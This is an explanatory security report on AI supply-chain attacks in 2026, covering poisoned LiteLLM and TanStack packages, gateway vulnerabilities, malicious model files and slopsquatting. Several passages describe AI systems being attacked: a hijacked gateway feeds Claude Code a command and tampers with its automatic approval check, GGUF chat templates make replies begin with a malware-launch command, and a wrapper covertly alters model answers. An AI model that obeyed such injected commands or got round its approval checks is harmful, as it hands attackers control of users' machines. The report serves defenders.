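The malware also installed a background service that regularly checked the attackers' server for more code. Uninstalling LiteLLM did not remove it. According to InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*, published by the security company Hudson Rock, investigators should look for a service disguised as system telemetry, the routine reporting of a machine's condition.

Every hour, the October backdoor looked up the address of the attackers' server in a file on GitHub, ran the credential stealer again, and downloaded and ran any code the server sent. The attackers could move to a new server by editing that file, without changing anything on the infected machines.

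Because the malware repeats hourly, the order of cleanup matters. If a team puts new passwords on a machine that is still infected, the malware can steal them within the hour. It is safer to disconnect the machine, revoke the old credentials from a clean machine, and rebuild the infected one before issuing new credentials. Datadog warns that reverting to an older version of the package is not enough, and recommends rebuilding critical systems from known clean images.

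Attackers sometimes did more than steal credentials. Datadog found that by 22 March, the infrastructure behind a related attack on npm was distributing a script for Kubernetes clusters. The script used time zone and language settings to identify Iranian systems. It deleted the files on those machines and forced them to restart, and it installed a backdoor on the others. The attackers could have sent destructive code to any machine that took instructions from them, so victims can't assume that a credential thief will leave their systems working.

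### How a worm turns victims into publishers

The LiteLLM malware stole publishing tokens, but there is no sign that it used them itself. Datadog describes an operator who moved from project to project with stolen credentials. A worm automates that step, so each new victim can infect others.

The same campaign included a worm called CanisterWorm, which was spreading on npm by 20 March. It looked for npm tokens on each infected machine and checked which packages each token could publish. It then published a new version of each package with the worm inside. It copied the original description so that the package's page looked normal, and it increased the last part of the version number, which by convention means a small bug fix. Many projects accept such updates automatically.

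Datadog's account of this wave includes 28 packages from one publisher, 16 from another and three more. The worm published some packages more than once, including eight consecutive versions of one package.

Most infections spread no further, because most people who install a package don't have permission to publish one. The worm keeps growing only if each infected publisher infects, on average, more than one other. It spreads faster through popular packages because more publishers install them. Quick removal slows it because fewer people install each bad version, but doesn't revoke the tokens the worm has already stolen.

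The best-known worm of this kind, Shai-Hulud, appeared on npm in September 2025. It searched developers' machines for credentials, posted what it found in public GitHub repositories, and used stolen npm tokens to infect its victims' packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages.

Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm that hit TanStack on 11 May 2026, spread in a similar way, but trusted publishing didn't stop it. *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the worm searched more than 100 places for credentials and installed itself in developer tools, including the code editor VS Code and the coding assistant Claude Code. Removing the bad package could therefore leave the worm on a developer's machine.

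Paganini attributes Mini Shai-Hulud to TeamPCP. The name alone doesn't show that the same people wrote the 2025 worm, since anyone can reuse a name or copy a technique.

Mini Shai-Hulud also spread beyond npm to two packages on PyPI. One was the library that Mistral AI's customers use to send requests to its models. The other came from Guardrails AI, which makes software that checks a model's inputs and outputs. Programs that import either library are likely to have access to a model provider's key.

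The immediate danger was to people who installed the libraries. A poisoned client library is not evidence that anyone reached Mistral's models or its customers' stored data. Likewise, the LiteLLM attacks are not evidence that anyone broke into the model providers whose keys LiteLLM handles.

### OpenAI: two incidents in six weeks

The Axios incident of 31 March led OpenAI to replace its Mac signing certificate. After the incident, the company sped up work on defences including better protection for credentials in its pipelines, a minimum release age for packages, and software to check the provenance of new packages.

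OpenAI had not finished rolling out the new settings when Mini Shai-Hulud struck 41 days later. Two employees' devices downloaded a malicious TanStack package. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that neither device had the new settings, which would have blocked the download. Of these settings, the minimum release age is the most likely to have blocked it, because the malicious versions were new. Checking provenance might not have helped, since the packages carried valid attestations.

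From the two devices, the attackers reached some of the internal source code repositories that the employees had access to. OpenAI confirmed that they stole "limited credential material" from these repositories. It said they took no other information or code, and it found no evidence that they had used the credentials or reached customer data or production systems. The company isolated the devices, ended user sessions, replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted code deployment. As with Axios, these are OpenAI's own findings, made with help from an outside forensics firm.

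The affected repositories also held the certificates and keys that OpenAI uses to sign its apps for macOS, Windows, iOS and Android. OpenAI doesn't say whether these were stolen, but it treated them all as exposed. With a signing key, a criminal could make a fake ChatGPT app appear to come from OpenAI. Because the keys were kept in source code repositories, an attack on two employees' devices could threaten trust in OpenAI's apps on all four platforms.

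OpenAI began re-signing its apps, but only Mac users had to do anything. They had to install an update by 12 June, their second required update that spring.

OpenAI worked with platform providers to stop new notarisation under the old Mac certificate. Notarisation is Apple's automated check of an app before distribution. Without it, macOS blocks a newly downloaded app by default, even if the signature is valid, though a user can override the warning. OpenAI also reviewed past notarisations and found no unexpected ones. It did not revoke the certificate immediately, because macOS might then have blocked people from downloading genuine apps or opening them for the first time. The delay left some risk for a month but avoided disrupting everyone who had not yet updated.

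The incident also shows a limit of introducing a defence in stages. OpenAI had chosen a setting that it says would have worked, and many of its other devices may already have had it. But an attacker can steal credentials without infecting every employee's device, and in this case infecting two employees' devices was enough.

### Counting downloads

Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads in October and PyPI's count of more than 119,000 in March measure how often computers fetched the poisoned files, not how many people or companies lost anything.

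Some downloads of a poisoned release have no victim, because security companies fetch new packages to examine them and other services copy all of PyPI to provide a local mirror. On a real user's machine, the malware still has to start, find a useful credential and send it past any network restrictions. The attackers then have to use the credential before somebody revokes it.

But a download count can be too low, since one download may end up on many servers. Wiz's estimate also seems to cover only the Python package and not the malicious Docker images.

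There is better evidence that the October attack had some victims, although no breach had been publicly confirmed by 26 October. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could reach, a sign of LLMjacking.

Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* gives an early figure of about 500,000 stolen credentials for March, but doesn't explain who counted them or how. Copies of one password in several files could increase such a total without giving the attackers any more access.

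### Does the March archive show 2,500 victims?

In August 2026, the security vendor CloudSEK estimated that the March attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 pipelines, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). In a statement quoted in CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations*, CloudSEK called the figures "reconstructed exposure" and warned against treating them as proof that every organisation on the list had been breached.

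The reported number of pipelines is probably a count of files. Hudson Rock obtained an archive of the stolen data and counted 433,909 files in it, almost exactly the reported number of pipelines. SOCRadar also describes these as captured files. One pipeline can produce a new file each time it runs, so the actual number of pipelines is likely to be much smaller.

Hudson Rock linked 118,829 of the files, about 27%, to 2,488 company domains, an average of 48 per domain. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* (2026) presents this as corroborating CloudSEK's research, but the matching totals suggest that Hudson Rock and CloudSEK studied the same archive. Their agreement makes the domain count more credible, but it isn't independent evidence that each organisation suffered a breach.

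Even linking a file to a company can be difficult. In one case, a developer's email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the pipeline belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. SOCRadar rates 56% of its records as high confidence, but the rating measures confidence about whose system a file came from, not whether anyone used the credentials in it. Volkswagen, for example, appears as a high-confidence match with 2,242 pipeline runs and no exposed secrets in the data. By contrast, another record lists 3,459 secrets from only six files.

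The list also misses some victims. Many files contain working passwords and keys but no company name, email address or recognisable server. The owners of these credentials may not know that the attackers have them, and won't find them by searching the archive for their company's domain.

The archive seems to be mostly a record of the Trivy attack, so calling this a LiteLLM breach is misleading. SOCRadar examined 2,188 organisation records and found that 2,085 (95%) showed data collection before 24 March, when the poisoned LiteLLM releases appeared. The earliest record is from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious version of Trivy. Some of these organisations may have installed LiteLLM later, but the attackers must have first got their data another way.

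The mix of pipeline services is consistent with this. Of the 1,156 records that name a service, 496 came from GitHub and 462 from GitLab. The tampered trivy-action works on GitHub, but Trivy itself runs almost anywhere, and the attackers had also poisoned its ordinary downloads and Docker images. Amazon cloud keys appeared in the records of 321 organisations and OpenAI keys in those of 157, so the stolen credentials were not mainly for AI services.

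Hudson Rock advises companies to look for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and to review their cloud logs from 24 March onwards. A company that ran the malicious version of Trivy on 19 March could follow that advice, find no trace of LiteLLM and miss the first five days of possible misuse. Searching for both tools and reviewing logs from 19 March would cover those days.

### Confirmed breaches and working keys

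Far fewer breaches have been publicly confirmed. The clearest case outside the AI industry is the breach of the European Commission. According to SOCRadar, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had entered one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts through the Trivy attack. They took about 91.7 GB of compressed data. The data contractor Mercor also disclosed a breach, and OpenAI confirmed that credentials were stolen in the later TanStack attack.

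Other victims may have chosen not to speak publicly, or may not know they were affected. It's hard to say how much of the gap between a handful of confirmed cases and 2,500 listed organisations is due to unreported cases, and how much to credentials that nobody used.

The attackers tried to use some of the stolen secrets. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) cites Wiz's finding that after the March attacks they moved from stealing secrets to checking them and exploring victims' systems in as little as 24 hours. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's summary of Wiz's investigation, they used TruffleHog, an open-source tool that can test whether a key still works. Defenders also use it to find their own leaked keys.

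Some keys kept working for much longer. TechRadar reports that in August the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont tested keys from the March theft and found some still valid, even though the affected organisation insisted it had replaced them.

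## How are AI gateways and model-serving tools attacked directly?

An attacker can steal keys from a genuine copy of LiteLLM if it has a flaw and the attacker can send it requests over a network. Unlike an attack through a poisoned release, this doesn't require the owner to install anything new. Pinning doesn't help, because it keeps the flawed version in place. Between April and November 2026, security companies and CISA reported attacks or attempted attacks on at least six flaws in LiteLLM and on several other AI tools.

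### What one gateway holds

A company's programs send their requests to the gateway with a "virtual key" that the gateway has issued. The gateway checks that key, then forwards each request using the company's real key for the model provider. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists what an attacker gets by taking over one LiteLLM server:

| On the server | What an attacker could do with it |
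|---|---|
| The master key | Administer the gateway and issue new keys |
| Keys for every model provider the company uses | Run models at the company's expense |
| The database password, and the key that decrypts stored credentials | Read the credentials that the database stores in encrypted form |
| Tokens for connected tools and AI agents | Get into the company's other online services |
| Prompts, answers and logs | Read source code, customer data and any passwords that staff pasted in |

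The attacker could also change the model's replies. In a demonstration, Obsidian Security's researchers took over a LiteLLM gateway that connected Claude Code to its model. They replaced the model's reply with an instruction to run their own command. Claude Code was in a mode where an automatic check, rather than the developer, approves each command. That check went through the same gateway, so the researchers tampered with it too. They gained control of the developer's computer after the developer typed only "hello".

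### A mistake in the login check

CVE-2026-42208, a publicly catalogued flaw in LiteLLM, was in the code that checks a caller's key. LiteLLM inserted whatever text the caller sent into a database query, so an outsider could send database commands instead of a key and might get back private records. This is called SQL injection, and programmers have known for decades how to prevent it. Because the flaw was in the key check itself, an attacker didn't need an account.

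The security company Sysdig recorded an attempted attack on LiteLLM on 26 April. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker immediately targeted the three database tables with the most valuable contents: virtual keys, provider credentials and server settings. When one table name didn't work, the attacker tried again with the capitalisation LiteLLM uses. Clark takes this as a sign that the attacker had studied the software. That may not have taken long, since LiteLLM's code is public and, as Clark also mentions, the notes on the fix named all three tables.

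Clark saw no sign that the attacker got a working key, and doesn't call the incident a breach. CISA had not listed the flaw as exploited when Clark wrote, but NIST, the US standards agency, now records that it is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

It's also unclear how much a successful attacker would have gained. Clark treats the keys in the provider credentials table as usable, but Obsidian Security found that LiteLLM encrypts them and stores the decryption key separately on the server. LiteLLM says the effect depends on how each company set up its gateway and database. But the settings table can contain the master key, so Clark's advice to replace every credential on an exposed server seems right.

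### A connection test that could start any program

LiteLLM can also connect models to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Some MCP tools are small programs that the gateway starts on its own machine. LiteLLM let users test a connection before saving it, and the test started whatever program the user's settings named.

LiteLLM checked that the user had a valid key, but not that the user was an administrator, so anyone with an ordinary key could run commands on the server. This flaw, CVE-2026-42271, affected versions from 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7, according to the official record, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026).

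CISA added the LiteLLM flaw CVE-2026-42271 to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 8 June and gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with it. A listing means CISA has evidence of real attacks, but it often includes little information about them. When Help Net Security published *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, it could find no details of the attackers or their targets.

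Security companies also put decoy servers online to see what attackers do. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers using the connection test to start a cryptocurrency miner. Their program also sent back a valid reply, so the test appeared to succeed. According to Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure*, Microsoft's researchers described attackers using the flaw to install a miner and steal keys.

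The attackers didn't necessarily need a LiteLLM key. LiteLLM uses Starlette, a general-purpose Python component, to handle web requests. Researchers at Horizon3.ai confirmed that a flaw in Starlette, CVE-2026-48710, let outsiders skip the key check and then run commands. Outsiders needed both flaws to take control of the server.

### From an ordinary account to full control

In February, Obsidian Security told LiteLLM about three flaws that together let an ordinary user take over the server. Obsidian published the details in June, after LiteLLM had released all the fixes.

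The first flaw was in how users create keys. A user can restrict a new key to certain functions, but part of LiteLLM treated the list of restrictions as a list of permissions. A user could therefore list every function on the server, including the administrators' functions, and get a key that could use them all (CVE-2026-47101). With that key, the user could edit their own account to become an administrator, because LiteLLM checked whose account it was but not what the user was changing (CVE-2026-47102). Administrators can upload Python code to filter requests. LiteLLM was supposed to confine this code, but the code could break out and run anything on the server (CVE-2026-40217).

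According to Obsidian Security, each part of the program was written as if another part had already done the checking. The repairs took from 24 February to 25 April, partly because users could write the same unchecked list through several other functions, and LiteLLM's developers had to find them all.

In October, researchers at Check Point described two more flaws that let anyone with an account take over a gateway. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that they affect versions before 1.83.9. Version 1.83.10 came out on 22 April, so the warning applied only to companies that had not updated for about six months.

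Keeping a gateway off the public internet gives limited protection against flaws like these, because employees can still exploit them. So can an attacker with access to the internal network and an employee's virtual key, which a poisoned release might have stolen.

### Gateways left open

Attackers can sometimes get in without exploiting a software flaw. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a study for Wiz, examined 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the public internet. Of these, 9.6%, or about 295, accepted the default master key or didn't ask for a key. LiteLLM used to treat every visitor as an administrator if the owner had not set up a login, but it has since changed this. LiteLLM's own staff also lost control of the master key that Jensen and Wang trace to a public repository.

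Shriki also found a flaw in how LiteLLM controlled access to its MCP tools (CVE-2026-59822). The gateway accepted both its own keys and login tokens from outside services such as GitHub. It treated any token it didn't recognise as one meant for an outside service and let the request through, so any made-up token worked. Shriki confirmed that hundreds of public servers were vulnerable. An intruder's options depended on which tools the company had connected and opened to all users. With a database tool, for example, the intruder might be able to query the company's data. Attackers used this flaw against Wiz's decoys, and CISA has listed it.

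Attackers can also use an open server even if they don't want its data. In Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, another decoy study, one attacker used a decoy to run an autonomous hacking agent against a French online shop. If the decoy had been a real company's server, the attack would have seemed to come from that company.

### The same mistakes in other tools

CISA added two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications from ready-made parts, to its catalogue within about a month. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) reported the first, CVE-2026-55255, on 9 July. The second, CVE-2026-9198, let outsiders combine several of Langflow's functions to run code without logging in. It affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities*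 (2026). On one of Wiz's Langflow decoys, an attacker hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder named after Claude Code's settings folder, where an administrator might not think to look.

CISA has also listed a flaw in GPUStack, which manages groups of the chips that run models. Brandefense, a security vendor, describes it as a "loopback-trust" bypass. In this kind of bypass, an outsider makes requests look as if they come from the program's own machine, so the program trusts them.

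vLLM, a widely used model-serving tool, had a flaw of a different kind. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reports that outsiders could use up a server's memory without logging in (CVE-2026-116177). The flaw involves Nemotron-VL, a family of NVIDIA models that handle images, and affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24. An attacker can't steal anything this way but can stop the model from answering, which is a loss of availability.

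Some flaws affect several products because those products share code. LiteLLM, for example, is only one of the programs built on Starlette. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA gave Starlette its own listing on 2 September, when it also listed flaws in LiteLLM and Kestra, a workflow automation tool.

Other products also include LiteLLM. MITRE's record of the connection-test flaw lists Red Hat's fixes for three versions of OpenShift AI, its platform for building and running models. A customer could have used OpenShift AI without knowing that it contained LiteLLM, but may not have been in danger, because a product can include LiteLLM's code without running the gateway.

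Developers can also repeat a mistake without copying any code. Wiz warns that any tool that tests an MCP connection by starting the named program has the same flaw as LiteLLM if an attacker can reach the test. Obsidian Security described an attack through the same kind of connection in Flowise, another tool for building AI agents (CVE-2026-40933).

### How long do defenders have?

Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit a flaw in LiteLLM's login check 36 hours and seven minutes after the flaw entered GitHub's global database, which feeds many companies' automatic alerts. LiteLLM had published the flaw on its own GitHub page almost four days before it entered the database, so teams that watched that page had about five days and seven hours to update before the attempt, rather than 36 hours.

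The flaw in LiteLLM's handling of administrators' code became public on 10 April, and Zenity's decoys recorded the first attempts to exploit it within five days. Over the next six weeks, the decoys received almost 600 such requests from eight internet addresses. There may have been only a few attackers, but they became more skilful, moving from simple probes to attempts to run commands.

Updating promptly would not have fully protected a company from those first attempts. Obsidian Security's timeline shows that the stable release with the full fix came out on 22 April, at least a week after the attempts began. An earlier release had restricted the function to administrators, but ordinary users could still make themselves administrators until the April release.

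Clark told SC Media that in 2025 attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a flaw, and that "today, we're measuring in hours". Clark credits AI with speeding up the work. The article gives no method for calculating the average, and comparing an average with one fast case exaggerates the change. In the same article, Hanah-Marie Darley of Geordie AI, a security company, says that fast exploitation isn't new but that attackers have become more precise.

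The date of disclosure may matter less for open-source software, because attackers can see a fix as soon as it is added to the public code. They can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw before anyone publishes a warning. Wiz says attackers often do this with AI tools, and advises companies to assume that somebody is already exploiting a new flaw. Decoys show how soon attackers try to exploit a flaw, but not how many real companies they break into, and for most of these flaws nobody has published that number.

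### What 295 security advisories show

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader view of the flaws in AI software than attacks on a few well-known tools can. It draws on 295 security advisories from GitHub's database, dated January 2025 to January 2026, that mentioned language models or related tools. The advisories cover 133 packages, of which 84 were built mainly around language models, including vLLM and LiteLLM. Another 16 often support such systems, and 33 had little to do with them.

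The researchers first counted the programming mistakes by the standard categories listed in the advisories. The most common mistake was letting outsiders insert code for the program to run (24 cases). Letting them insert commands accounted for 22 cases, as did unsafe deserialization. Deserialization means rebuilding a program's objects from stored or transmitted data, and some methods run code hidden in that data. vLLM had a flaw of this kind. Combining the study's figures for each registry shows that about 65% of the flaws were rated high or critical, and about a fifth had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

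Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 100 advisories, leaving out the unrelated packages, and sorted them by risks specific to language models. An advisory could have more than one label, and 37 did. They labelled 44 as supply-chain risks, 20 as "excessive agency", which means a model can do more than it should, and 18 as prompt injection, where somebody plants instructions in the text that a model reads. In one pattern they found repeatedly, an attacker's prompt influenced what the model passed to a tool, and the tool ran the unchecked output as a command.

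Shifat and colleagues conclude that AI software has the same kinds of programming mistakes as other software, but that attackers reach them in different ways. The first finding is partly a result of the method, because the standard categories describe known mistakes, and whoever files an advisory about a new kind will probably choose the nearest old one. The supply-chain label, which covers 44% of the cases, includes ordinary flaws in libraries that other programs use, so not all of those cases were attacks like the one on Trivy.

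### Are these tools unusually insecure?

The advisory study has no comparison group of ordinary software, so it can't show how these tools compare with it. Counts of known flaws can't show this either, because they depend partly on how closely people have looked. LiteLLM pays people to report flaws, at least four security companies have studied its code, and Shriki's team used Claude Code to search it. A less popular gateway might have just as many flaws that nobody has looked for.

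The individual mistakes are ordinary. Christopher Jess of Black Duck, a software security company, called the October flaws "familiar application security failures". Obsidian Security makes the same point about its own findings.

LiteLLM's youth and popularity explain some of this, but probably not all. Developers have repeatedly fixed one instance of a problem and left another unfixed. Zenity recorded almost 3,000 attempts to exploit a flaw that LiteLLM had supposedly fixed in 2024. The attackers tried to make the gateway send its master key and provider keys to their servers. On 26 November, the security company VulnCheck listed two more LiteLLM flaws as exploited, one of which again involved starting programs for MCP connections. Torres (2026), in *LiteLLM LiteLLM*, notes that CISA had not confirmed either.

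Toolmakers also choose insecure defaults. Wiz says most AI tools, including Langflow, Flowise and Ollama, come without a login switched on. This is convenient for a developer trying out a tool on a laptop, but dangerous if the same setup ends up on a public server.

Some of the danger comes from what the tools are designed to do. A LiteLLM administrator can still start programs on the server through MCP, which Obsidian Security considers a trade-off rather than a flaw. Any future bug that lets an attacker become an administrator will therefore probably give them control of the whole machine. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, told SC Media that companies should assess gateways as they would a secrets manager, the software that stores a company's passwords and keys. About one in ten of the gateways that Shriki scanned were open in much the same way as a secrets manager left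 on the public internet with its default password, which few companies would allow.

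## Can model files and coding assistants carry an attack?

Both can carry an attack. Some model files contain code that runs when the file is loaded, and a coding assistant may follow instructions that reach it through a package, an add-on or a model. The clearest harm to real organisations came from the Nx attack of August 2025, in which malware stole credentials and used the victims' coding assistants to look for more. Attackers have also published working malware as models and as add-ons for AI agents, but studies of these mostly count uploads and downloads, not victims. Conjunctive poisoning, which hides an attack in the code around an unaltered model, has so far been demonstrated only in research.

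### Files that store instructions

A model's weights are just numbers, so a program that loads them also needs instructions for assembling them into a working model. Pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, stores these instructions as a list of steps. One step can import a Python function, and another can run it on input supplied by the file. These steps normally rebuild the model's layers, but an attacker can write steps that start a program on the user's machine as soon as somebody loads the file, before anyone uses the model.

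In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast code-based formats like Pickle with data-based ones such as Safetensors and GGUF, which can hold only certain kinds of data. Pickle is still common. Of the 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories they examined, all created between July 2025 and June 2026, 929 (9.3%) used it. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and one Pickle-based model had 7.2 million downloads a month. A company that refused all Pickle files would have to convert some mainstream models or do without them.

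Some repositories contain code as well as weights. If a model has a new design that the standard libraries don't yet support, its publisher can include Python files that define the model and a configuration file that points to them. Hugging Face's loading library runs these files only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Once the setting is on, a safe weight format doesn't protect the user, because the code can run before the program reads any weights.

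ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that the security company JFrog found on 24 November. A new account published a fake Llama model whose files stole credentials. An AI agent had built the model and apparently tested it on its own machine, so the first secrets leaked were the agent's, including an API key and a database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victim.

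The safety of data-based formats also depends on the program that reads them. Keras, a framework for building models, has a newer file format that is supposed to be safe, but in early 2025 researchers disclosed a way to run code from it even in Keras's safe mode (CVE-2025-1550). *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack misused Keras's own loading functions. One Hugging Face scanner got a rule to detect the attack, but others still missed it weeks later.

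### How many models on Hugging Face are malicious?

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, used a system that loads a model, gives it made-up input and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to another computer. Loading one model can produce thousands of harmless requests, so their system traces each request back to the step that caused it, then compares the sequence with 195 attack patterns. One pattern is reading a file of credentials and then sending data to an outside address.

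A test of 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026 found 41 malicious ones among the 105,000 on Hugging Face, about one in 2,600. It found none among the 40,000 on ModelScope and Kaggle.

Few of the 41 were serious attacks. The paper's main text counts two as real-world malware, while a note on its data counts four, so many of the others may have been tests or demonstrations. One of the two gave an outsider control of the machine that loaded it. It was labeled as a Qwen2 model with about 300 MB of weights, but the file was 10 kB. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it.

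Most scanners inspect a file without running it, and they raise many false alarms. Ali and Case ran four of them on 10,000 models and checked by hand the 565 that the scanners flagged between them. Only eight were malicious, which means about 70 false alarms for every real find. The scanners look mainly for risky functions, many of which harmless models also use. Among popular models, Qin and colleagues found 21 Pickle files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and all 21 were harmless. A team that sees this many false warnings will probably start to ignore them.

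Safety labels on model files can also be wrong. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes malicious test files in the Skops format that Hugging Face labelled "Safe" because none of its scanners could read them.

Running the models avoids many false alarms but misses some attacks. The researchers' system caught five of the eight malicious models they confirmed by hand. Of the three it missed, two crashed before they could do anything and one only read a sensitive file. If the system missed the same share elsewhere, the total on Hugging Face would be closer to 65 than 41, though eight models are too few for a reliable estimate. Malware that waits for a particular input could also go undetected in a short test.

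Digregorio and colleagues used a similar method on 77,974 Hugging Face models. It flagged 23, or about one in 3,400, and all 23 were malicious. The two results make it more credible that malicious models are rare, but both methods could miss the same well-hidden attacks.

The rate is also a poor guide to any one user's risk, because attackers imitate models that people are looking for. In *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, Antipov (2026) reports on a batch of fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

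### Attacks that leave the weights alone

An AI application usually has a wrapper, code that prepares the prompt, sends it to the model and tidies up the answer. The wrapper takes its settings from metadata files. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) point out that companies routinely verify model weights but rarely protect these other files. They built an attack that pairs a benign model with an altered wrapper and altered metadata.

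The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the metadata contains two fingerprints. An attacker computes one from the marker with a secret key, and the other from the wrapper's own text, ignoring comments and extra spaces. When the application runs, the wrapper recomputes both and compares them with the metadata. The attack is "conjunctive" because both must match for the wrapper to change the model's answer before the user sees it. Otherwise, the user gets the normal answer.

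The researchers tried this with 15 models, using harmless changes such as adding a banner. The wrapper's decision was correct every time, and the change was visible in 90–100% of answers. On six of seven benchmarks, the model's score moved by less than two percentage points, so ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the attack. On the seventh, an image-captioning test, the score fell because the added text counted as part of the caption. The researchers also uploaded a demonstration app to Hugging Face and GitHub, and neither site raised a security warning.

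The wrapper acts after the model has finished and hardly depends on which model it is, so testing 15 models adds less than it might seem to. The attack is essentially a malicious program running alongside a benign model, and the researchers acknowledge that code with hidden conditions is not new. Their better point is that users will take whatever the application shows them as the model's own answer. A wrapper could quietly weaken a disclaimer or move one product up a list of recommendations.

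The design also has two practical weaknesses. The secret key is not in the published files, so someone has to supply it on the machine that runs the application. Attackers who host the application themselves can do this easily, but those who only publish files for download would need another way to deliver the key. The wrapper also checks its own text, so a developer who copies it and edits the code, as the researchers expect developers to do, will usually switch the attack off by accident.

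File fingerprints don't catch the attack. The weights match the official ones because nobody changed them. If the attacker published the whole bundle, the fingerprints for the wrapper and metadata match too, because the attacker published those as well. Scanners that check one file at a time find two meaningless strings in the metadata and an innocent-looking marker in the wrapper. A person who read the wrapper closely might still ask why it can change the model's answers.

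The change still appeared in 66–82% of answers after the researchers applied various scanners, filters and signatures. The drop is hard to interpret because some of it must come from how the tests displayed and read the answers. In one test, the researchers signed only files such as the weights, which should not affect an unsigned wrapper, but visible changes still fell from 98% to 75% for one Llama model.

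Arif and colleagues say that signing the whole bundle blocks the attack. Signing helps if somebody alters an honest publisher's bundle, but not if the publisher is the attacker. They also propose checking the wrapper against a trusted copy each time it runs, but acknowledge that this fails if the trusted copy is malicious.

Within about three months, real attackers were using a simpler version. GGUF files include a chat template, a short script that arranges the user's text in the form the model expects. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. Two had a Windows program for remote control attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. On 26 November the attacker changed these two models'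 templates so that every reply began with a command to unpack and start the program.

Printing a command doesn't run it, so the attack still needed a person or an AI agent to run the command. The "victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads. Copies of the two models from before 26 November also lacked the trigger, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Hugging Face has since blocked all five models, according to Dobler's *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (2026).

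### Package names that models invent

Code generated by a model sometimes comes with instructions to install a package that doesn't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker can exploit this without breaking into any system. The attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the made-up package names from the answers and registers malicious packages under those names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected almost 200,000 code samples from five models in April 2026 and checked the package names against both registries in November:

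| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share of affected answers partly because it refused or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. An earlier study used the same prompts to test models from 2024. On average, 5.2% of mentions were affected for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best models have hardly improved since then, but DeepSeek's open model now does about as well as the commercial ones.

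The five models had 104 invented package names in common. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several AI companies at once, although the registries block some of these names.

The list of shared names was public by mistake for six months, which let Churilov test whether attackers use such lists. During that time, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the models had invented, or about 1%. They registered names on the public list no more often than the others, but the test could only have detected a roughly tenfold increase. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them to keep attackers out.

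These rates probably leave out some successful attacks. Churilov counts a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model suggested it, so a name that an attacker had registered before April would count as a real package. Churilov also found at least 23 suggested names that had once hosted malware, so the models were still recommending packages that the registries had taken down.

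Checking that a package exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half the names invented by small models running on a user's own machine already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Some of its prompts were deliberate bait, so its results are weak evidence about everyday use.

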